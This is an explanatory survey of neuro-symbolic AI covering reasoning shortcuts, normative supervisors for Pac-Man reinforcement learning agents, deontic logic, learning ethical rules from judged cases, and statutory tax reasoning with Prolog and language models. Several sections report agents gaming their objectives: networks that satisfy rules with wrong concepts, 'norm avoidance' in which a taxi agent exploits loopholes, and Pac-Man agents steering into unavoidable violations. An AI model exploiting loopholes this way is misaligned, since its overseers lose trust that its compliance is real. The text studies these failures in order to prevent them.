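Weighted model counting is hard because a program that does it can also count the solutions of any formula. If every probability is one half, each assignment of n variables has the weight 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the result by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. Counting a formula's solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether it has one. Weighted model counting is therefore #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that a program can quickly check one by one. No known method is fast in all cases.

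Programs save work by first rewriting the formula as a circuit. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a review, gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The network gives a probability of 0.9 to the red light and 0.2 to the pedestrian. Adding them counts the case with both twice and gives 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. The rule can be rewritten as "a red light, or no red light and a pedestrian". These alternatives exclude each other, so the probability of stopping is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. A compiler rewrites the whole formula so that the alternatives at every "or" exclude each other and the parts at every "and" share no variables. It then replaces "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication.

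One pass through the circuit gives the probability, and a second pass gives the derivatives that training needs. Each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size, and training can reuse the circuit thousands of times. But the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula, so in bad cases the compiler runs out of time or memory.

A sum is easier to compute if people can exploit its structure. Two four-digit numbers, written as eight images of digits, allow 100 million combinations. *DeepProofLog* (2025) adds the numbers column by column and keeps track only of the probability of a carry. Each column then involves at most 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so the whole sum needs at most 800.

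When no such structure is available, engineers can approximate. Marra and colleagues describe methods that sample some of the assignments, that train a second network to predict the result, or that narrow a lower and an upper bound until time runs out. Only the bounds come with a guarantee about the error. (The solver need not be differentiable for any of this, although people often assume so.)

### Right answers from wrong symbols

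Even when the calculation is exact, the network may not learn to read digits. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of the task with three images, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can meet this requirement by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a case where a network fits the training labels as well as any network could, but its symbols don't match the true concepts. Longer training doesn't help, because the loss is already as low as it can go.

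They also show how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in an example, r(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the answer that the rule derives from a set of concepts. The network predicts every label correctly if

β(r(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The correct reading, r(g) = g, always satisfies this, and every other reading that does is a shortcut. Take three bits whose label is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. Four of the eight combinations are even and four are odd. A network that processes all three bits together can report any even combination in place of any other, and likewise for the odd ones. This gives 4⁸ = 65,536 readings that fit every label, only one of which is correct. More data can't help, because the training data here already contain every combination.

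The original digit task avoids the problem because the program uses the same network to read each image separately. A pair of 3s has to add up to 6, so the network has to read a 3 as a 3. If one network reads both images together, it can report "0 and 8" for every pair that adds up to 8. Marconato and colleagues trained such joint networks until they had 30 with a nearly perfect fit for each method. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7 percent of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9 percent of those with semantic loss, and all of those based on Logic Tensor Networks, a method that uses fuzzy logic. When the networks read each image separately, none of the three methods produced shortcuts. DeepProbLog's success with sums therefore owed much to reading the images separately, as well as to the rule of addition.

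The driving rule shows why a shortcut can be dangerous. Suppose a car's network outputs "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car stops every time it should. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that in an emergency the ambulance may ignore red lights if there are no pedestrians. If someone steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs only "red light", so the ambulance drives on, and a shield that relied on the same network would not stop it.

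This example is hypothetical, but it follows directly from the rule, which doesn't train the network to tell the two concepts apart. The car's explanation of its stops would also be false, since it would cite a red light that isn't there. A formal check that the car always stops for pedestrians would pass only because the network never reports a pedestrian. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure, in which a model satisfies "if P then Q" by always predicting that P is false.

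### When the training data leave pairs out

Using the same network for every image stops being enough when some combinations are missing. In a dataset called MNIST-EvenOdd, training includes only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, and no pair mixes an even digit with an odd one. The even pairs give four equations for five unknown digits:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

The odd pairs give 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. Solving these equations with digits from 0 to 9 gives six possible readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, so 36 in total. (Marconato and colleagues count seven of each, but the equations seem to allow only six.) One of these readings gets every sum right but every digit wrong. It reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3; 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5; and 4 and 9 as 7.

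The trained networks did much the same. Semantic loss gave an F1 score of 99.3 on the sums but only 0.2 on the digits. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3, and DeepProbLog scored 85.1 and 0.1. The first two systems would have looked excellent if only the sums had been tested.

A remedy can rule out every shortcut in theory and still fail in training. For example, labeling the digits 4 and 9 leaves only the correct solution to the equations, but those labels alone left DeepProbLog at 0.1 and Logic Tensor Networks at 0.2, and raised the model with semantic loss only to 21.5. Training may settle on a solution that fits the sums and ignores the few labels.

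Another remedy requires the network to retain enough information to redraw the images, which should prevent it from giving two digits the same name. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, had already discussed the limits of this approach and of concept labels. For the three bits, redrawing would cut the number of readings from 65,536 to 576. But on MNIST-EvenOdd a network can keep all ten digits distinct and still swap even and odd digits, reading 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. Redrawing alone had no measurable benefit. Combined with concept labels and a penalty for using some digits much more often than others, it brought the digit score to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 for semantic loss.

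*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needed fewer labels. It replaced the usual output layer with prototypes, which are reference points that the network compares with each new image. With one labeled image per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 percent on Kand-Logic, a task with images of simple shapes. These are the best results so far with so little labeling. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept form clusters, which is plausible for digits and simple shapes but less so for pedestrians at night. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review that appeared in the same month, still lists an effective remedy without heavy labeling as an open problem.

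### More tasks

Training on a second task can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. Marconato and colleagues tested this with the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network trained only on the sums can get them right while reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. A network trained only on the products can read 2 as any digit, because 2 is only ever multiplied by 0. Each task rules out the other's shortcuts. For example, the wrong reading for sums turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1, which gives 1 instead of 0.

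All three methods scored 0.0 on the digits when trained only on sums, between 37.6 and 78.1 when trained only on products, and at least 98.3 when trained on both. Training on both tasks was the most reliable remedy in the experiments, but it requires finding a second task that uses the same concepts and separates the ones the first task confuses. For the car, the ambulance's emergency rule would be such a task if it were part of the training from the start.

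### Concept labels on real roads

For a more realistic test, Marconato and colleagues used BDD-OIA, a dataset of frames from real driving scenes, 16,000 of which are for training. The system must predict four actions, such as stopping or turning left, from 21 yes-or-no concepts. If every combination of concepts occurred, about 10⁹⁰³ different ways of reading the concepts would predict all the actions correctly.

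The main alternative to DeepProbLog here is a concept bottleneck model. It learns named concepts from labels, and usually also learns how to get from those concepts to an answer instead of using given rules. The version in this test also had some extra concepts without labels.

| Method | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| … with a penalty for uneven use of concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
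| … with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| … with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Network trained only on concept labels, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Adding concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points and lowered its action score by about three. Even the network trained only on concept labels scored just 60.3 on concepts, so shortcuts can't explain all of the errors. Some of the errors come from the labels. Marconato and colleagues found that many frames in which a left turn was correct lacked the concepts that would justify it.

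The concept bottleneck model predicted the concepts best and did better on actions than any version of DeepProbLog that used concept labels. With these labels available, the rules therefore don't make the predictions more accurate in this test. But unlike a learned second step, they guarantee that the system never predicts "stop" and "move forward" together.

The labels are also the main expense, and DeepProbLog's appeal was that it could do without them. Marra and colleagues describe bottleneck models that get their concepts from a pretrained vision-language model instead of human labels, but these can inherit that model's errors. Removing the fixed rules doesn't remove shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes 2025 research on "joint" shortcuts, which arise when a model learns both the concepts and how to get from concepts to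 answers.

### Uncertainty estimates

If the labels don't determine which concept is present, the network could at least output probabilities that reflect the uncertainty, so that an engineer could see which concepts need labels. Suppose the car has to stop and nothing shows whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian. A sensible estimate assigns a probability of one half to "only a red light" and one half to "only a pedestrian", and the rule holds in both cases.

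A network that predicts the two concepts independently can't express this. If it gives each a probability of one half, the probability that neither is present is one quarter, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.75 and the loss rises to 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if at least one concept has a probability of 1, so training pushes the network towards a certainty that the data don't support. *Constraint-Based Analysis* credits a 2025 study with showing that this independence assumption prevents models from representing their uncertainty correctly. Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a choice made in a particular model, and that DeepProbLog's rules can express concepts that depend on each other.

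The penalty for uneven use is a cruder way to reduce overconfidence. It favors models that use each value of a concept equally often, which suits digits but not driving scenes. BDD-OIA has 5,381 annotations of a red light and only 163 of a person, so a network that reported people in half of the frames would be wrong about most of them. The penalty still improved results on the driving concepts by about nine points. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the penalty alone raised DeepProbLog's score for sums from 85.1 to 98.1 but left its digit score at 0.1. It raised the digit score of Logic Tensor Networks to 53.9 but lowered their score for sums from 98.1 to 81.9.

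### Finding shortcuts before training

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the data and what the network can express. *Constraint-Based Analysis* studies how hard it is to decide whether a set of rules allows shortcuts, and mentions RSBench, a 2024 collection of test tasks that includes formal procedures for this check. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) builds on work that groups shortcuts that differ only by a relabeling of the values. In the three-bit example, flipping the first two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is even, so each shortcut has a counterpart with those two bits flipped.

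On MNIST-EvenOdd, such a check would find the 35 wrong readings and show that adding a single pair, 0 and 1 with its sum of 1, rules them all out. Training might still miss the correct reading, as it did when the labels for 4 and 9 had also ruled out every other one.

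## Making a learning agent follow ethical norms: the Pac-Man experiments

A network trained with a penalty for breaking rules can still break them after training, as the invalid grid paths showed, and so can a system that learns to act. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, which picks an action for every state, to maximize the expected total reward.

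Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna have tested ways of adding norms to such agents on the arcade game Pac-Man. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes their main system. Pac-Man moves through a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. He gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for winning, and loses 1 for each step. Touching a ghost ends the game and loses him 500 points. After he eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts are temporarily "scared", and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. The norm is unimportant in itself, but it conflicts with the score, so it tests whether a method can make an agent give up reward.

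The obvious method is to subtract points for each ghost eaten. With a penalty of 250, eating a ghost loses 50 points overall, so the agent should usually leave it alone. But if the path through the ghost also raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, that is worth another 100 points, and the agent can expect to gain 50 points overall by eating the ghost. The agent therefore breaks the norm whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A larger penalty makes this rarer, but the agent acts on learned estimates of future reward, which can be wrong in situations it seldom met in training.

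### What a shield assumes

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues presented a well-known version for reinforcement learning in 2018. As Neufeld (2022) explains in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a program builds this kind of shield from a specification in linear temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about sequences of states, such as "the car never enters the crossing while the light is red". The abstraction is a simplified model of what can happen after each action. The shield keeps the agent out of unsafe states.

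That guarantee requires a correct specification and correct perception, as any such check does. It also requires an abstraction that covers everything the real environment can do, and at least one safe action must remain available. Pac-Man has no safe action when he is caught between two scared ghosts, so a shield for the vegan norm would have to look far enough ahead to keep him out of that position.

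Some norms are also hard to write in temporal logic. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, point out that temporal logic cannot properly express an obligation that takes effect because someone has broken another one. They wanted to include such obligations and to be able to change the norms while the agent was running, whereas Alshiekh's shield is fixed before the agent starts. They therefore used a logic made for norms.

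### Obligations and the white fence

*Deontic logic* adds obligation to ordinary logic. O(p) means that p is obligatory, so O(¬p), where ¬ means "not", means that p is forbidden. If O(¬p) does not hold, p is permitted.

In Standard Deontic Logic, the oldest system, if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q), and nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. These two principles fail on *contrary-to-duty* norms, which apply once another norm is broken. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a standard example in which a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Let f stand for "there is a fence" and w for "there is a white fence".

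1. O(¬f): there must be no fence.
2. If f, then O(w): if there is a fence, there must be a white one.
3. f: the owner has put up a fence.
4. From 2 and 3: O(w).
5. A white fence is a fence, so w implies f, and O(w) implies O(f).
6. From 4 and 5: O(f), so there must be a fence.
7. Line 6 contradicts line 1.

Two sensible rules and one fact have produced a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the fence must be black. Rewriting the second rule as O(f → w), "it must be that any fence is white", avoids the contradiction, but the rule then adds nothing to line 1. "No fence" already implies both "any fence is white" and "any fence is black", so both obligations follow from line 1 alone.

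Real norms also have exceptions. In Neufeld's traffic example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. To connect these two norms, a program needs a third, which is that turning right counts as proceeding. This third norm is *constitutive*, meaning that it links an abstract word in a rule to a concrete action.

The Vienna group chose defeasible deontic logic, which handles exceptions by letting stronger rules override weaker ones. An obligation follows only if some rule for it applies and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. A permission acts as a *defeater*. The right-turn rule, for example, blocks the prohibition but doesn't oblige anyone to turn. Each obligation also needs its own rule, so an obligation to have a white fence doesn't create an obligation to have a fence, even though white fences are fences.

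### From a game state to a permitted move

The normative supervisor sits between the trained agent's perception and its policy. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is at column 2, row 5.

1. The supervisor turns the state into facts: Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position, and that the ghost is scared. It leaves out the food pellets, since no norm mentions them.
2. It adds constitutive norms for this state. If Pac-Man goes north, he reaches (2,4). The ghost is one step from there, so it counts as being in range to the north.
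3. A theorem prover called SPINdle combines these with the vegan norm. Eating the ghost is forbidden, and going north could mean eating it, so going north is forbidden. (The ghost may move away, but the rules are deliberately cautious.)
4. The supervisor removes north from the list of possible moves, and the policy chooses the remaining move with the highest expected reward.
5. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor gives each a score, the number of rules it applies minus the number it defeats. The policy chooses among the moves with the top score, and the supervisor saves a report of the situation.

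The policy does not change, and the supervisor needs no model of how the ghosts behave. In later tests, the prover took about 1.1 milliseconds per query, with rarely more than 50 rules.

### Forty-three ghosts

Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies. The "hungry" one learned to eat scared ghosts. The "safe" one could not tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so it learned to avoid both. The 2022 journal article tested each for 1,000 games:

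| Policy | Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 / 870 |
| Hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 / 20 |
| Safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 7 / 60 |
| Safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 5 / 15 |
| Hungry | blue ghost off limits | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 790 |
| Hungry | vegan, power pellets off limits | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |

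The supervisor cut the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate from about 1,740 to 43 without reducing its wins. The average score fell by about 400 points, but roughly 340 of those were points for ghosts it no longer ate.

In the first trial, in 2021, the hungry vegan agent complied fully and ate no ghosts, but that trial covered only 100 games. Later reports show that nearly all the violations in the longer trial happened when scared ghosts closed in on Pac-Man from two sides. Neufeld and colleagues prove that only this trap and a similar one in a dead end can leave him without a compliant move. So the supervisor guarantees that Pac-Man never knowingly breaks the norm when he could comply at that moment, but it doesn't keep him out of these traps.

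The word "knowingly" matters because a ghost can become scared after the supervisor checks a move. In the 100-game trial with only the blue ghost off limits, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost this way. They entered a power pellet's cell at the same time, and the game made the ghost scared before deciding who ate whom. Neufeld and colleagues then added a norm against entering a few dangerous spots while a ghost was near, and reported that it eliminated violations. One eaten ghost in 100 games is too little evidence that the norm had this effect, and no blue ghosts were eaten in the 1,000-game test without the extra norm either.

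The safe policy ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games without a supervisor or any information about the norm, and it scored as well as the supervised hungry agent. For this norm, an engineer could have got most of the benefit of supervision by training the agent to avoid all ghosts. The blue-ghost variant is a better demonstration of the supervisor because, without retraining, the supervised hungry agent kept eating orange ghosts and left the blue ones alone.

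But changing the norms without retraining can make Pac-Man lose most of his games. When the supervisor put the power pellets off limits, he won only 13.9 percent, even though he could still win by eating the ordinary food. The policy often ranked a blocked move first and sometimes ranked standing still second, so he stayed in place until a ghost caught him. When Neufeld and colleagues closed off whole regions around the power pellets, he couldn't reach some of the food and lost every game.

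### Choosing the least bad action

The score in step 5 gives every norm equal weight. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, who held that when commands in the Vedas conflict, one should prefer the command that clashes with the fewest others. The score is a poor guide when one violation is much worse than another. It also depends on how the programmer wrote the norms, since a norm split into two rules counts twice.

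Hatschka and colleagues let the programmer rank norms instead. They use *answer set programming*, in which a solver looks for consistent sets of statements, and they write each norm as a constraint that the solver may break for a penalty. Penalties have levels, and no reduction at a lower level can make up for an increase at a higher one. In their example, from Plato, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to the hospital. Keeping the promise is at level 2 and helping the child is at level 3, so the solver derives that she must help the child. Penalties within a level add up, so the programmer can make three small obligations together equal a large one. The fence example becomes a penalty for any solution that has a fence but no obligation that it be white.

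Contrary-to-duty norms can also help in the trap. Neufeld and colleagues supplemented the vegan norm with one requiring Pac-Man to stand still if he does eat a ghost. They modeled it on a puzzle by the philosopher James Forrester, in which Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must murder him gently. They replayed a recorded trap with one ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest. Every available action still broke the vegan norm, but moving east or west now broke the new norm too, so the supervisor recommended only stopping.

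Hatschka and colleagues also rebuilt the supervisor with their method. Under the vegan norm, their Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 for the original, and the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. With only the blue ghost off limits, their version won 90.6 percent of games. The original won 89.3 percent in its 1,000-game test, so there may be no real difference in win rate. Hatschka and colleagues compare their result with 94 percent for the original, and suggest that their version wins less often because it will lose a game to avoid eating a ghost. The 94 percent matches the original supervisor's trial of only 100 games.

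### Using the prover during training

Neufeld argues that a supervisor that only filters moves can make an agent inefficient, like a driver who learns that a road is private only on reaching the gate and has to turn back, when knowing in advance would have led them to take another route. She therefore uses the prover during training too. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of the game score and one of future violations. Whenever the prover derives that the chosen action is forbidden, the second estimate receives a penalty of −1.

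She proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every estimate of future violations and leaves their order unchanged. This is true of the violation estimates on their own, but the agent must also combine them with its estimates of the score. One of her methods adds the two, with a weight on the violations. Doubling the penalty then has the same effect as doubling the weight, so choosing the weight raises the same question of how much a violation should count. A published algorithm can calculate a large enough weight for a known environment. In her other method, the agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the best expected score.

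She tested the approach on a tiny five-by-three-cell maze with one ghost and on the full maze. "Norm-trained" here means the method that uses a weight. On the tiny maze, the ranking method gave the same results.

| Maze | Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | ordinary | no | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Tiny | norm-trained | no | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
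| Tiny | ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Tiny | norm-trained | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| Full | ordinary | no | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Full | norm-trained | no | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Full | ordinary | yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Full | norm-trained | yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the tiny maze, norm-training and supervision worked best together. With norm-training alone, Pac-Man still ate 142 ghosts, and supervision alone ruined the agent's play. With both, the agent got its highest score and ate only one ghost, by accident at the power pellet. On the full maze the differences are small. Neufeld concludes that norm-training works better than supervision there, but the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games could easily be chance.

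On the full maze, the ranking method failed by making Pac-Man stay at his starting position, where he could not break any norm. The norm-trained agent also failed there. When Neufeld gave it permission to eat blue ghosts, it continued to avoid both blue and orange ghosts. Its inputs counted nearby ghosts without their colors, so it could not learn a norm that depended on color. After she split the count into one input for each color, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

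This kind of training can't capture contrary-to-duty norms, because the prover outputs only whether an action is forbidden. Smith would receive the same penalty for a gentle murder as for a brutal one. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts another technique from safe reinforcement learning to minimize penalties for violations. It reports case studies in which the technique captures contrary-to-duty norms, exceptions, and obligations that extend over time.

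### Learning the rules from judged cases

In all these experiments the researchers wrote the norms themselves. Norms could also come from professional codes of ethics, but these use abstract words like "honesty" and "confidentiality". Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, note that experts can hardly write detailed rules for every situation in which such words apply. They propose learning the missing rules from cases that people have judged, and use customer-service chatbots as their test case.

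The method is *inductive logic programming*. A program receives background knowledge and positive and negative examples, and searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Several systems have used this method to learn when one action is ethically preferable to another, or "supersedes" it. MedEthEx did this for medical dilemmas, and EthEl for software that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine.

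Here is an invented case of EthEl's kind. A patient refuses a dose, and the software must either call a doctor or respect the refusal. Judges have decided five cases:

| Case | Harm from missing the dose | Patient understands the risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | yes | respect the refusal |
| 2 | some | yes | respect the refusal |
| 3 | some | no | call the doctor |
| 4 | serious | yes | call the doctor |
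| 5 | none | no | respect the refusal |

A simple learner starts with the rule "always call", which is wrong in cases 1, 2 and 5. Adding the condition "at least some harm" removes cases 1 and 5. Adding "the patient does not understand the risk" removes case 2 and leaves only case 3, so the learner keeps this rule. Case 4 still needs an explanation. Starting again, the learner finds that "serious harm" covers it and none of the negative cases. The result is two rules:

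- Calling supersedes respecting the refusal if there is at least some harm and the patient does not understand the risk.
- Calling supersedes respecting the refusal if the harm is serious.

Anyone can read these rules and dispute them, and five cases were enough to produce them. Dyoub and colleagues consider both points decisive in ethics, where judged examples are scarce. But with so few cases, a single verdict can change the rules substantially. If the judges had decided to call the doctor in case 2, the rule "call if there is at least some harm" would fit all five cases on its own, and the system would ignore the patient's understanding.

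The learner also can't use a consideration that nobody recorded. If the patient's reasons for refusing swayed the judges in case 2, the rules will never include those reasons.

### Whose ethics?

Using judged cases therefore moves disagreements about ethics from the rules to the verdicts and the choice of judges, without settling them. Dyoub and colleagues want ethicists to approve learned rules by consensus, which assumes they can reach one. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 systems and had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify the ethical theory behind each. After several rounds of discussion, the three still could not agree on four of the papers. Since experts can't always tell which theory a finished system follows, they are unlikely to agree on which theory a system should follow.

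Some writers conclude that machines should not act on their own where people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that not acting is also a moral choice, and that a ban would mean losing benefits such as fewer traffic accidents. This is a fair argument against a general ban, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two rules a car should follow.

The supervisor does make the choice visible, so a regulator could read the vegan norm, object to it and have it replaced. That is impossible when the norm exists only in the weights of a policy. The agent won 13.9 percent of games when the power pellets were off limits, which suggests that it would often need retraining after a norm is replaced.

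### How far Pac-Man generalizes

Pac-Man's supervisor receives the exact position of every ghost and has at most five moves to check, so it can apply "do not eat ghosts" by calculating distances on a grid. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the game offers little opportunity to work with meaningful ethical norms. In 2022 they added that in other settings the supervisor's reasoning would be only as accurate as the agent's information about its surroundings. The ambulance had the same weakness, since its network never reported pedestrians.

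The rules also get harder to write. Hatschka and colleagues found that even the simple Pac-Man norms needed a substantial number of constraints. In their example, an agent ordered to see to it that a child stays dry must avoid wetting the child and may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming. Someone must therefore write down the many ways a child can get wet. Legal rules avoid part of this work because their exceptions are already written out, and so do the narrower checks on software agents.

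The experiments suggest that a prover can enforce norms with exceptions and priorities without adding much time, provided the facts are reliable and someone can spell out what counts as a violation. They don't test whether people can supply those facts and definitions for a norm that matters.

### Making a norm go away

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis that Benoît Alcaraz (2026) defended at the University of Luxembourg, tries to cover every step from people's differing views to a trained agent. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, gives a learning agent a set of advisors that represent stakeholders, as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio. Each norm comes with arguments about whether it applies in the current state. For a norm against speeding, the argument "this is an emergency" might attack the claim that the norm applies. "The patient has already been delivered" might then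 attack the emergency argument, which restores the norm. The system works out which arguments survive, and the agent learns from the resulting judgment.

Writing all these arguments by hand would be slow, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from data. He tests the agent in several versions of a taxi simulation, measuring reward and violations. He also compares the extraction algorithm with a standard classifier on several datasets.

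While building the system, he noticed a problem that affects every method in this section that allows exceptions. In what he calls *norm avoidance*, an agent exploits loopholes in its norms, much as agents sometimes exploit flaws in a reward. Suppose a taxi may not use the bus lane unless it is carrying a patient to the hospital. An agent trained to get across town quickly could learn to pick up a patient first, just to use the lane. This breaks no rule, so a prover would find every move compliant.

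In one variant of the Vienna experiments, Pac-Man was forbidden to eat ghosts until his first violation, after which he could eat any ghost. He broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain "vegan" norm, which always forbids eating them. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the later ghosts rewarded the agent for getting into situations where eating the first one was unavoidable, and they suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation. The variant does give the agent an incentive to break the norm, but the rise in violations, from at most 43 to 55, is small enough to be chance.

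Forbidding agents to change which norms apply would be too strict, because it would also rule out changes that designers intend, such as Pac-Man keeping the vegan norm from applying by staying away from the power pellets. Alcaraz's tests of his countermeasures therefore vary whether the agent or an outside event removes the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by removing the norm. A taxi sent to collect a patient makes the same moves as one that collects a patient in order to use the bus lane. To tell them apart, a supervisor needs the taxi's assigned goal as well as its location and next action.

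## Checking decisions against tax and benefits law

A tax statute already contains much of what the Pac-Man researchers had to write themselves, including definitions, priorities between rules and long lists of exceptions. It also deals largely with recorded facts, such as ages, dates and incomes. Researchers wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986 and Canada's income tax act in 1987. Researchers now use such programs to do calculations that a language model might get wrong, and to check the reasons that agencies give for their decisions.

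### From statute to tax bill

Dora is 70 and lives apart from her husband under a decree of separate maintenance. Her taxable income is $30,000 before one last deduction, which is for older taxpayers. Four rules, simplified from an old version of the US Internal Revenue Code, settle what she owes:

1. A person who is legally separated under a decree of divorce or separate maintenance does not count as married (section 7703).
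2. A taxpayer aged 65 or over may deduct $600 (section 63).
3. If the taxpayer is neither married nor a surviving spouse, replace "$600" in rule 2 with "$750" (section 63).
4. If an unmarried person's taxable income T is over $22,100 but not over $53,500, the tax is $3,315 + 0.28 × (T − $22,100) (section 1).

Programmers often write such rules in Prolog, a language that consists of facts and if-then rules. The derivation is short:

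5. From the decree and rule 1: Dora is not married.
6. No fact makes her a surviving spouse, so under the closed world assumption, which Prolog uses, she is not one.
7. From 5, 6 and rule 3: her deduction is $750, so T = $29,250.
8. From 5, 7 and rule 4: her tax is $3,315 + 0.28 × $7,150 = $5,317.

A program without rule 3 would have charged her $5,359, which is $42 too much. The exception comes after the general rule and depends on a definition in a distant section, both of which are common in statutes.

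### The SARA questions

The standard test of this kind of reasoning is SARA, which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) presented in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They simplified nine sections of the tax code, including the three in Dora's case. For each subsection they wrote one short case where it applies and one where it doesn't, and a law professor checked the cases. This gave 276 yes-or-no questions. They then combined pairs of cases into 100 longer ones, where the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes.

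They also translated all the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand. The facts use 61 basic predicates for events such as marriages and payments. For example, "Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993" becomes a marriage event with two participants and a start date. The program answered every question correctly. The learned models of the time did poorly, even a version of the language model BERT with extra training on 900 million tokens of court decisions.

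The comparison favored the program, which received the cases in logical form, while the models had to read them in English. Holzenberger and colleagues present the program mainly as proof that a reasoning engine could solve the whole dataset if it interpreted language perfectly. They also warn that a small mistake can make the program fail completely.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now do much of the translation. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared three methods on the 100 questions about amounts:

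- **Direct:** the model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax itself.
- **Full translation:** the model writes both the relevant statutes and the facts in Prolog, and a Prolog engine calculates the tax.
- **Facts only:** the engine uses the hand-written statutes, and the model translates only the facts. As examples, it sees the five most similar cases with their hand-written translations.

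If a Prolog program fails to run or takes more than ten seconds, the system gives no answer and refers the case to a human expert. Jurayj and colleagues also tried a stricter version that answers only when two separate attempts agree.

They then estimated what each system's mistakes would cost. If the answer is too high, the cost is the amount overpaid. If it is too low by more than both $5,000 and 10 percent of the true tax, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. Smaller shortfalls cost nothing. An unanswered case costs $270, the official estimate of what an average American spends on filing.

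| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | refer every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| o3 | direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
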